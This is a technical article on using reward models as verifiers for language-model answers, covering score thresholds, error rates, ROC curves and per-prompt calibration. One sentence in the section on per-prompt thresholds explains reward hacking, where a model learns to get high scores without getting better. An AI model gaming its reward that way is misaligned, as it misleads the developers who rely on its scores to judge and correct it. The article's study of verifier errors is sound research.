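# Reward models as verifiers for language-model outputs: score thresholds, accept sets and their error trade-offs

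## Reward models, verifiers and the two kinds of error

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good or correct the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among several answers to the same question. In both uses, they often have to decide from the score whether to keep or discard a response. The two possible errors are keeping a bad response and discarding a good one.

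The choice arises because a language model samples its answers, so asking it the same maths question many times produces different solutions, some right and some wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, but at least one of the 32 answers was right for 77.2% of the questions. This share is called pass@32 (pass@N in general). Someone with the answer key can reach 77.2% by discarding the wrong answers. Without the key, taking the most common answer, or majority vote, got 45.5% of the questions right.

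The remaining 32 points come from questions where the model wrote a correct answer but the vote selected a wrong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, defined as pass@N minus the share of questions on which the selection method returns a correct answer. Closing the gap requires a way to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without the answer key.

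### Two ways to train a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text at the last token into a single number. What that number means depends on the training data.

The most common recipe starts from preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, then ties preferences to scores. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

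P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the reward model's score. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

averaged over all comparisons, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The model then puts the probability of the observed preference at about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push them apart in the right direction.

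The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Each comparison uses responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to one question alone would not change the loss either. A score of 3 can therefore belong to a good answer on one question and a poor one on another. This holds even when the developer builds the pairs from correctness, with a right solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected, because the model learns which of the two is better but training doesn't fix a score above which a response is correct.

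The other recipe labels each response on its own as correct (c = 1) or incorrect (c = 0) and trains the model to output a probability p that it is correct. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as the model becomes confident in the wrong direction. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the response is correct and 2.30 if it is not. Here the scale does have a meaning across prompts, at least by design. Whether responses with a score of 0.9 are in fact correct nine times in ten is an empirical matter.

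The word "verifier" in this field goes back to an early version of that second recipe, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model, the generator, to write solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer matched the key. On these labels they trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict correctness after each token of the solution. Their main runs used squared error as the loss, and cross-entropy made a negligible difference. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

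Cobbe and colleagues called their model a verifier, but it is strictly a reward model, since it outputs a probability, not a verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the word just as broadly, for any function that scores responses. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a reward model returns a real number, which is only a proxy for the 0 or 1 that a verifier returns. This narrower usage is more convenient for discussing thresholds. A reward model becomes a verifier when someone sets a minimum score for acceptance.

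### Whole solutions, single steps and prompted judges

Training labels based only on final answers count a solution as correct even when it reaches the right number by flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on GSM8K. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on every step, and it needed fewer labels. But Uesato and colleagues found that they needed either step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it to get the steps right. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they reduced the share with reasoning errors to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best system.

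Outcome reward models score a whole solution, while process reward models score each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one of each for the MATH dataset of competition problems. For the outcome model, they checked final answers automatically and used the prediction at the last token as the score. For the process model, they paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a ten-step solution scores about 0.60 and a twenty-step solution about 0.36, so the product slightly favors shorter solutions. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference to their results.

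An LLM judge needs no training of this kind. It is a general language model prompted to grade a response, and it answers in text, such as a mark out of ten or a yes or no. These coarse marks produce ties. In one test on pairs of agent runs in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge that gave whole-number marks tied 10.9% of the time. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, gave a continuous score and no ties. A judge that uses this method returns a number on a fine scale, as a reward model does, and the difference is that the reward model was trained on labels for the purpose.

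### Exact checks and where they run out

For some tasks, a program can check an output without a learned score. If a maths problem has a numerical answer, an answer checker extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a key. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks every inference in a proof written in its formal language.

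Rule-based answer checkers and unit tests both make errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers very rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of the right ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors in training. On general-science questions they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Trivial differences can cause a rejection. *TinyV* (2025) gives the examples of a response that omits the extra spaces in the key's version of f(x)=2x, and one that ends an interval in ∞ where the key has +∞. The rejection rate also depends heavily on the data. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one checker rejected 8% of correct answers on one maths dataset and 22% on another. As an example of wrong acceptances, *Checking the Checkers* describes a chain of rules that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or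 larger. Unit tests have the opposite weakness of accepting incorrect code, since they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

These faults can be repaired. The larger limitation is that exact checks need an answer key or a formal proof, which the interesting cases lack. A person who has the key to a new problem has no use for the model's answer. A theorem has no final number to compare, and the derivation itself has to be right, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) notes in describing a model built to write and check proofs. Lean can check a derivation only after a person or system has translated it into Lean, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that this does not work for every proof. They describe human grading, the remaining option, as expensive, noisy and hard to scale. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to become rarer as problems grew more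 complex.

Developers train and test reward models on problems that have an answer key, then rely on them for problems that don't. Without a key, nobody can simply count the reward model's mistakes, so it is important to measure them properly on problems that have one.

### Counting the errors

Take 100 responses to one question, 20 of them correct. A verifier accepts 32: 16 correct and 16 incorrect.

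| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Rejected | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines four ratios for a single fixed question, as in this example. The base accuracy π is the share of responses that are correct before filtering, 20/100 = 0.2. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, 16/20 = 0.8. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, 16/80 = 0.2. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 16/32 = 0.5.

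The verifier gave the right verdict on 80 of the 100 responses, and still half of what it let through is wrong. (A verifier that rejected everything would also be right 80 times.) Incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by four to one, so a fifth of the large group is as many as four fifths of the small one. In general,

precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

If the verifier's two rates stay the same, precision rises to 0.8 on an easier question where half of all responses are correct. It drops to about 0.08 on a question that the generator gets right only one time in fifty.

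The GSM8K experiment from the beginning shows the same effect in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* randomly flipped some of a perfect verifier's verdicts. With 10% flipped (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1), the share of questions with a correct selected answer fell from 77.2% to 53.1%. It was 28.7% with 30% flipped, well below the majority vote, and 21.1% with 50% flipped, no better than picking blindly. A verifier that checked only the format of the response did about as badly, at 21.3%, because good format was only weakly related to correctness.

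With the average base accuracy of 20.9% and a 10% flip rate, the formula gives a precision of about 70%, well above the 53.1% that selection achieved. The gap is probably due to large differences in base accuracy between questions, which the average hides, so base accuracy is best considered prompt by prompt. Easy questions supply most of the accepted responses and raise the pooled precision, but selection has to return one answer for every question, including those where nearly every accepted answer is wrong and was accepted only because its verdict was flipped.

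These ratios also depend on what counts as correct. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) treats correctness as membership in a set that depends on the task. The set might contain programs that pass the unit tests, or solutions with the right final answer, however they reached it. If an LLM judge supplies the standard, the set contains the responses that score above a chosen threshold. The judge is then correct by definition, so an error rate measured against it shows only how often another verifier disagrees with the judge.

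Judging solutions by their final answers can mislead. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and their verifier gave it a low score. The final-answer standard counts this as a false negative, a correct response rejected, although a teacher reading the solution would have agreed with the low score. For full proofs, experts have to set the standard. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts a false positive when a verifier accepts a proof in which an expert has marked at least one error, and a false negative when it rejects a proof that experts have approved. In one of its false negatives, a verifier rejected a valid proof because it built the Borel σ-algebra, a family of sets, from closed intervals instead of open ones.

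Papers use different denominators for the "false positive rate". *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 code patches that passed their unit tests but differed from the reference fix, found 4 of them wrong, and reported a false positive rate of 1.85%. That is the share of wrong patches in a group of accepted ones, which is similar to one minus precision. The FPR as Dorner and colleagues define it would divide by all the wrong patches, including those that the tests caught. In the table above, the 16 wrongly accepted responses are 50% of the accepted responses but 20% of the wrong ones.

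## From a score to an accept set

Once someone has chosen a threshold γ, a reward model divides the possible responses to a prompt x into those it accepts and those it rejects. The accept set contains every response with a score at or above the threshold:

A(x) = { y : r(x, y) ≥ γ }.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare the accept set A(x) with the set of correct responses, written here as T(x). False positives are responses in A(x) but not in T(x), and false negatives are responses in T(x) but not in A(x).

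The true and false positive rates measure how well the two sets match, and they count each response by how often the generator writes it. If μ(A) is the probability that a generated response falls in the set A, then

TPR = μ(A ∩ T) / μ(T) and FPR = (μ(A) − μ(A ∩ T)) / (1 − μ(T)),

where A ∩ T contains the correct responses that the verifier accepts, and μ(T) is the base accuracy π. Since μ depends on the generator, the same accept set can have different error rates with different generators. A reward model that gives high scores to solutions with mixed-up units does no harm to a generator that never mixes up its units.

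A made-up example with six responses to one question shows what a threshold can and cannot do.

| Response | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Correct | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

At γ = 2 the verifier accepts a, b and c, which are two of the three correct responses and one of the three incorrect ones. At γ = 3.5 it accepts only a. No threshold accepts a, c and d without b, because a threshold cuts the ranking at one point without reordering it. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would change the value of γ at each cut but not the possible accept sets.

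Raising γ can only remove responses, so each accept set contains all the stricter ones. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a training method from 2023, was an early use of this nesting. The language model writes several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. The developers then fine-tune the language model on the outputs that pass a threshold. They can repeat the filtering and fine-tuning with a higher threshold each time, using fewer but higher-scoring outputs, before the improved model writes a new batch. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies the method by scoring maths solutions and programs with a binary reward, so there is no threshold to choose. *ReST-RL* (2025) also filters by reward, but it has the model write new continuations from the beginnings of accepted responses rather than training it to copy those responses.

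### One reward model on one question

Mukherjee and colleagues built their verifiers on a single GSM8K question, the second in the test set. They chose it because it was the earliest question that a small Llama model got wrong in two independent attempts. They put five worked examples from the training set before the question and drew 10,000 responses from each generator at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They then labelled each response with a rule-based answer checker.

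For two of the generators, gemma-3-4b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that topped the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. They normalised the scores and accepted every response that scored above γ. Each value of γ gives a verifier with its own TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the ROC curve, and the area under the curve was larger for the Llama responses than for the Gemma ones. For each generator, they then picked the verifier with an FPR of 0.3.

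Finding the γ that gives an FPR of 0.3 requires knowing which responses are incorrect. One has to sort those responses by score and place γ so that 30% of them score above it. If 6,000 of the 10,000 responses were incorrect, γ would be just below the 1,800th-highest score among them. The resulting verifier is also fairly lenient. At a base accuracy of 0.2, an FPR of 0.3 limits precision to 0.45, even if the verifier accepts every correct response.

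Their other construction, which they call explicit, involves no reward model at all. They used it with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They set two numbers by hand: the share s of all responses that the verifier accepts, and Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. Because s = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, these two numbers fix both error rates:

FPR = s − πJ and TPR = s + (1 − π)J.

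In the earlier table of 100 responses, s was 0.32, J was 0.6 and π was 0.2, which gives the table's FPR of 0.2 and TPR of 0.8. To fill the accept set, Mukherjee and colleagues ranked the correct responses by the probability the generator assigned them and added them, starting with the most probable, until they reached the required share. They did the same with the incorrect responses.

Nobody can use an explicit verifier on a new question, because building one requires knowing which responses are correct. Its purpose is to test formulas for sampling with an imperfect verifier when the error rates are known exactly. The experiments in the main part of the paper use explicit verifiers, so their close fit with the theory supports the mathematics but does not show that reward models are reliable.

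Even the Skywork experiment provides little evidence about reliability, because it covers only one question. It includes thousands of incorrect responses, so it estimates the FPR on that question precisely, and the FPR in a fresh sample of the same size would probably be within one or two percentage points of 0.3. But someone who applies a threshold without an answer key needs to know how much the FPR at a fixed γ varies between questions. The experiment also uses only two fairly small generators, so it doesn't test how the reward model would handle a stronger generator's mistakes. Llama has the larger area under the curve on this question, but the order might reverse on another question.

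### Why one threshold may not fit every prompt

With a reward model trained on preferences there is a more basic reason to expect γ to behave differently on different questions. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, like the ten extra points in the earlier example. Then

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + C(x) − r(x, y_r) − C(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

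The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for r′ and r.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude that preference data cannot determine the score, and warn that any non-linear transformation of it will be sensitive to the unknown C(x). A threshold is a strongly non-linear transformation because it turns every score into a 0 or a 1.

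Suppose a reward model scores a right answer to one question 2.0 and a wrong answer 0.5. On a second question, it scores a right answer −1.0 and a wrong answer −2.5. The training loss is 0.20 on both questions. A threshold of γ = 1 accepts only the right answer to the first question but rejects both answers to the second. A threshold of γ = −2 accepts only the right answer to the second question but accepts both answers to the first. No single γ works for both questions. If the scores on the second question were three points higher, γ = 1 would work for both, but the training loss would be the same, so training does not favor those scores.

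Best-of-N avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt. The model in this example would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so such a benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem. In ReST-style filtering, however, raising a threshold shared by all prompts would first drop the prompts with a low C(x), even if their responses were good.

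The proof shows only that the loss doesn't force scores to be comparable across prompts. But a real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt and may well give similar scores to similar answers. Testing whether one γ works reasonably well for a particular model therefore requires labelled responses to many prompts.

The cancellation also depends on both responses having the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require the prompts to match. If annotators compare a response to prompt x₁ with a response to prompt x₂, the difference in scores contains C(x₁) − C(x₂), and the loss does change. If enough such comparisons link the prompts, only a single constant shared by all of them remains free. The paper recommends cross-prompt comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more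 in quality, which under its assumptions improves the annotations. These comparisons would also put thresholds on a common scale, but someone would still have to find the score at which acceptable responses begin.

### Probabilities and judge marks

For a model trained on correctness labels, however, adding a constant to the scores changes the loss. Wang and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds that the response is good. Suppose that responses with an output of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, for an average loss of 0.325. Adding 1 to their log-odds would raise the output to 0.96 and the loss to 0.360.

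If the probabilities are calibrated, the precision of the accept set is the average probability of the responses in it, which is at least γ. With γ = 0.9, at least nine in ten accepted responses would be right over the whole collection, though not necessarily on each question. This guarantee doesn't limit how many correct responses the verifier rejects. A model that outputs 0.5 for every response is perfectly calibrated on a collection where half of the responses are right, but it can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

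An LLM judge also uses a scale that is meant to be the same for every question. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the judge reasons about an answer and then marks its correctness from 0 to 10. Whole-number marks allow only 11 scores, so all thresholds between 7 and 8 give the same accept set. Dorner and colleagues ran the judge five times on each answer and averaged the marks, which allows 51 scores.

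Averaging scores across runs doesn't separate answers at the top of the scale, because many get full marks in every run. Even at the highest threshold, resampling until acceptance often stopped after a few draws. To simulate a stricter verifier, Dorner and colleagues rejected some of the top-scoring answers at random. This reduces the TPR and the FPR by the same factor, so each accepted answer takes more samples but precision doesn't improve.

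Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, got rid of ties in the judge test described earlier, and it also works for a trained reward model. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Suppose it gives two responses a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for the first and on a 6 for the second. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so a threshold of 7 separates them. Using the most likely rating instead of the average reduced benchmark performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

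A fine scale, such as that of Bradley–Terry scores, is no use for setting thresholds if its levels have no fixed meaning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* therefore adds labels of absolute quality during training, which push bad responses towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. The labels reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On RewardBench, with the ratings grouped into the same three levels, the error was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels.

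Experts also picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the model with quality labels mostly placed them in the top and bottom ranges. The result is encouraging, but these responses are an easy test for a threshold because the hardest cases lie between the two groups.

### Giving each prompt its own threshold

If C(x) differs between prompts, one remedy is to measure each score against other responses to the same prompt. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) does this in training by dividing the difference between two rewards by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, because the spread of scores also varies between prompts. The equivalent for a threshold is to subtract the prompt's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. C(x) cancels out because it raises each score and the average by the same amount. *InfAlign* (2024) also calibrates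 the reward against a reference model before training, and its experiments suggest that this reduces reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without getting better.

Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that beats a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, their reference is a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, no stock reply would do, so they sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model before alignment training and estimate the 85th percentile of their scores. They then train on

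u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference score. Below the reference, u rises almost in step with the score, and well above it u is nearly flat. It acts as a soft threshold, with little to gain from improving a response that has already passed. Take two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At the penalty strength in their example, training on the raw score would make the second response about ten times as likely relative to the first as it was before. Training on u would make it only 1.01 times as likely.

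Percentiles suit correctness much less well than helpfulness, where a response can always be better or worse than another. A cut at the 85th percentile accepts 15% of the generator's responses to every question, however many of them are right. If half are right, the TPR can't exceed 0.3. If one in fifty is right, precision can't exceed 0.13, even with a perfect ranking. If none are right, the verifier still accepts 15% of the responses, all of them wrong. Normalising by the average has a similar flaw, since some responses always score above average unless all the scores are equal. These methods remove C(x), and with it any information in the score about whether the whole batch is bad.

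Another remedy is to add a calibration layer. A common choice is p = σ(a · r + b), with a and b fitted to responses whose correctness is known. This turns the score into a probability, so a threshold of 0.9 on p is easier to interpret than a threshold of 3.7 on r. But if a is positive, p rises whenever r rises, so each threshold on p gives the same accept set as some threshold on r. The layer can't correct offsets that differ between prompts unless it also takes the prompt into account. In the example with two questions, no values of a and b would make one threshold work for both.

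### A "reject all" option

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the question that they put to annotators. Besides choosing between the responses, an annotator can reject all of them. The probability of choosing response y_i is then

P(choose y_i) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j))),

and the probability of rejecting all is 1 divided by the same denominator. The 1 stands for the reject option, whose score is 0 by definition. R(x, y) is the log-odds of choosing y over rejecting everything, so the natural rule is to accept a response when R is above 0.

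This extra option fixes the zero point. If two responses have scores of 1 and −1, the annotator picks the first with probability 0.67, the second with probability 0.09 and neither with probability 0.24. If both scores rise by 2, the first response is still about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the second, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the probability of rejecting both falls to 0.04. The loss now depends on how often annotators reject everything, and a constant C(x) no longer cancels. An annotator can be stricter on a factual question than on a creative one, and the model can learn both standards with the same threshold of 0.

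With only one response, the formula reduces to σ(R), the probability in the correctness recipe. For maths problems with an answer key, the labels already set a zero point, so the reject option is mainly useful when people compare responses and there is no answer key.

Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews from the IMDB dataset. They fine-tuned a very small language model to write positive reviews, then had it continue the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier, instead of human annotators, scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counted as acceptable. They simulated each choice by adding random noise to the scores of two continuations and the reject option, then picking the highest. The noise was large enough that, in a comparison between just the two, the reject option would beat a continuation with a perfect score about 27% of the time. Rho and Lee trained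 the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

They then compared two ways of using it with up to 32 samples per prompt. The first took the highest-scoring of 32 samples and accepted it if its score was above 0. The second took the best of 16 and accepted it if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and accepted the best of all 32 if that scored above 0.748.

| | Threshold of 0 | Raised thresholds |
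|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | 177 | 336 |
| Precision | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| TPR | 95.4% | 65.7% |
| FPR | 54.1% | 15.8% |

A threshold of zero alone was a poor safeguard, letting through more than half of the unacceptable responses among the winners. The FPR over everything the model wrote could be much lower, because a winning unacceptable response has outscored all the others and is therefore harder to catch than an ordinary one. The raised thresholds cut wrong acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but increased wrong rejections from 74 to 548, which is roughly three more good responses rejected for each wrong acceptance avoided.

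Rho and Lee also fixed the score of the reject option at 0 for every prompt, so the simulated annotators applied the same standard to all of them. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a reward model can learn a different zero point for each prompt, which is the main attraction of the method.

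## How moving the threshold traces an ROC curve

Each of Rho and Lee's two settings gave one TPR and one FPR. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of these rates that thresholds on one score can produce. It plots the TPR against the FPR as γ falls from above the highest score, where the verifier rejects everything, to the lowest score, where it accepts everything.

The ROC curve comes from signal detection, where an operator decides whether a noisy trace contains a signal. Dorner and colleagues credit it to *The theory of signal detectability* by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). For a reward model used as a verifier, correct responses are the signal, incorrect ones are the noise, and a false positive is a false alarm. Mukherjee and colleagues' abstract expands ROC as "region of convergence", an unrelated term from signal processing, but their appendix uses the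 usual meaning.

### Building the curve from labelled responses

The curve for one prompt starts at the bottom left, with γ above the scores of all the labelled responses. As γ is lowered, it passes the responses one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Each correct response moves the curve up by 1 divided by the number of correct responses, and each incorrect one moves it right by 1 divided by the number of incorrect responses. This made-up example has five of each, so every step is 0.2.

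| Score | Correct | Step | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | yes | up | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3.9 | yes | up | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3.1 | no | right | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.7 | yes | up | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.2 | yes | up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | no | right | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | no | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | yes | up | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| −0.6 | no | right | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| −1.4 | no | right | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a perfect score, the curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then right. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would, on average, follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

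The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.80 here. The AUC is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. There are 25 ways to pair a correct response with an incorrect one, and the correct response has the higher score in 20 of them, which also gives 0.80.

Plotting tied responses one at a time can make the AUC depend on their order. Suppose the response at 1.5 had scored 2.2, tying with the correct response above it. No threshold can separate the two, but stepping up first would give an AUC of 0.80 and stepping right first would give 0.76. The method in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* therefore counts all the responses with the same score before plotting the next point. The curve then moves diagonally, each tied pair counts as half a win, and the AUC is 0.78. Ties matter most for LLM judges, because a judge with 11 possible whole-number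 marks gives a curve of at most 12 points, including the two ends.

The generator's base accuracy does not affect the shape of the ROC curve. If the generator produced every incorrect response twice, the curve would have twice as many steps to the right, each half as long, and its shape would be the same.

### Three thresholds on one curve

The counts below are for an example verifier at three thresholds. They cover 1,000 responses to a question with a base accuracy of 0.2, so 200 of the responses are correct. The medium threshold has the same error rates as the earlier table of 100 responses.

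| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Precision | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 190 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.80 | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 0.04 | 0.40 | 80 | 32 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Straight lines from (0, 0) through the three points to (1, 1) complete the curve. They divide the area below it into four strips. The area of each strip is its width in FPR times the average of the TPRs at its two ends:

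AUC = 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.875 + 0.50 × 0.975 = 0.854.

With so few points, joining them with straight lines noticeably affects the area. If the TPR instead stayed flat until the next threshold, the area would be only 0.779.

### What AUC, J and precision leave out

Most of the AUC comes from thresholds too loose to be useful. In this example, 88% of the area lies where the FPR is above 0.2, and less than 1% lies at or below the strict threshold's FPR. If the strict threshold accepted only 20% of the correct responses instead of 40%, its precision would drop from 0.71 to 0.56, but the AUC would drop only from 0.854 to 0.834. Raising the medium threshold's TPR from 0.80 to 0.89 would more than restore the AUC. Two reward models with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at a strict threshold.

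One remedy is the partial AUC, which measures the area over a limited range of FPRs. Dorner and colleagues mention a 2003 proposal by Dodd and Pepe for medical tests, and a 2024 version by Shi and colleagues that also caps the TPR. Up to an FPR of 0.2, the area under the example's curve is 0.104 out of a possible 0.2, while random guessing would get 0.02. The partial AUC still averages over thresholds, but only those that somebody might choose.

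Youden's J, introduced in 1950, is the height of the curve above the diagonal at a single threshold. In the example, it is greatest at the medium threshold. J doesn't depend on base accuracy, so one percentage point of TPR always counts as much as one point of FPR, even though a point of TPR there is 2 correct responses and a point of FPR is 8 incorrect ones. The lenient threshold therefore has a higher J than the strict one, although two thirds of the responses it accepts are wrong.

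J does determine precision once the base accuracy π and the accepted share s are known. Substituting the earlier formula TPR = s + (1 − π)J into precision = π · TPR / s gives

precision = π + π(1 − π) · J / s.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for resampling until acceptance. The medium threshold has J = 0.60 and accepts a fraction s = 0.32 of the responses, so filtering adds 0.16 × 0.60 / 0.32 = 0.30 to the base accuracy of 0.2. The strict threshold has a lower J of 0.36, but its gain is larger, at 0.51, because it accepts only 0.112 of the responses.

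Precision, in turn, changes with base accuracy, as the earlier example showed for the medium threshold. The other two points on the curve behave the same way:

| Base accuracy | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

High precision on a strong generator's responses may therefore reflect the generator more than the verifier. Precision also doesn't measure how many correct responses the verifier rejects, which is 60% at the strict threshold.

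The curve has no axis for the threshold γ, so two generators can have the same curve but reach a given point on it at different thresholds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found signs of this in the scores of 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give, because the earlier difference had come mostly from the larger model's answers, right and wrong, scoring higher.

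### Concave curves and coin flips

The slope of the curve shows how good the responses are in each range of scores. In the example, the three thresholds divide the 1,000 responses into four ranges.

| Band of scores | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above strict | 80 | 32 | 71% | 10 |
| Strict to medium | 80 | 128 | 38% | 2.5 |
| Medium to lenient | 30 | 240 | 11% | 0.5 |
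| Below lenient | 10 | 400 | 2% | 0.1 |

The medium threshold has a precision of 50%, but only 38% of the responses it adds to the strict accept set are correct.

The slope falls from each band to the next, so the curve is concave, meaning that it never lies below a straight line between two of its points. As *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains, concavity means that a higher score always goes with an equal or higher chance of being correct. Machine-learning papers often call such curves convex, while psychologists and medical researchers call them proper.

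A verifier can also reach error rates between those of two thresholds by choosing between them at random. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that using one rule with probability p and another with probability 1 − p gives the weighted average of their FPRs and of their TPRs. Choosing the strict and medium thresholds with equal probability gives an FPR of 0.12 and a TPR of 0.60, halfway along the line between their points. The verifier then accepts every response above the strict threshold and a random half of those between the two thresholds. It accepts 216 responses, of which 120 are correct, for a precision of 0.56.

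This justifies the straight lines in the example. If the real score allows more than three thresholds and its curve is concave, the curve lies on or above these lines, so the AUC is at least 0.854. On the line from (0, 0) to the strict point, a coin flip decides whether to apply the strict threshold or reject everything. Precision stays at 0.71 along this line, which is why Dorner and colleagues gained no accuracy by rejecting some of the top-scoring answers at random.

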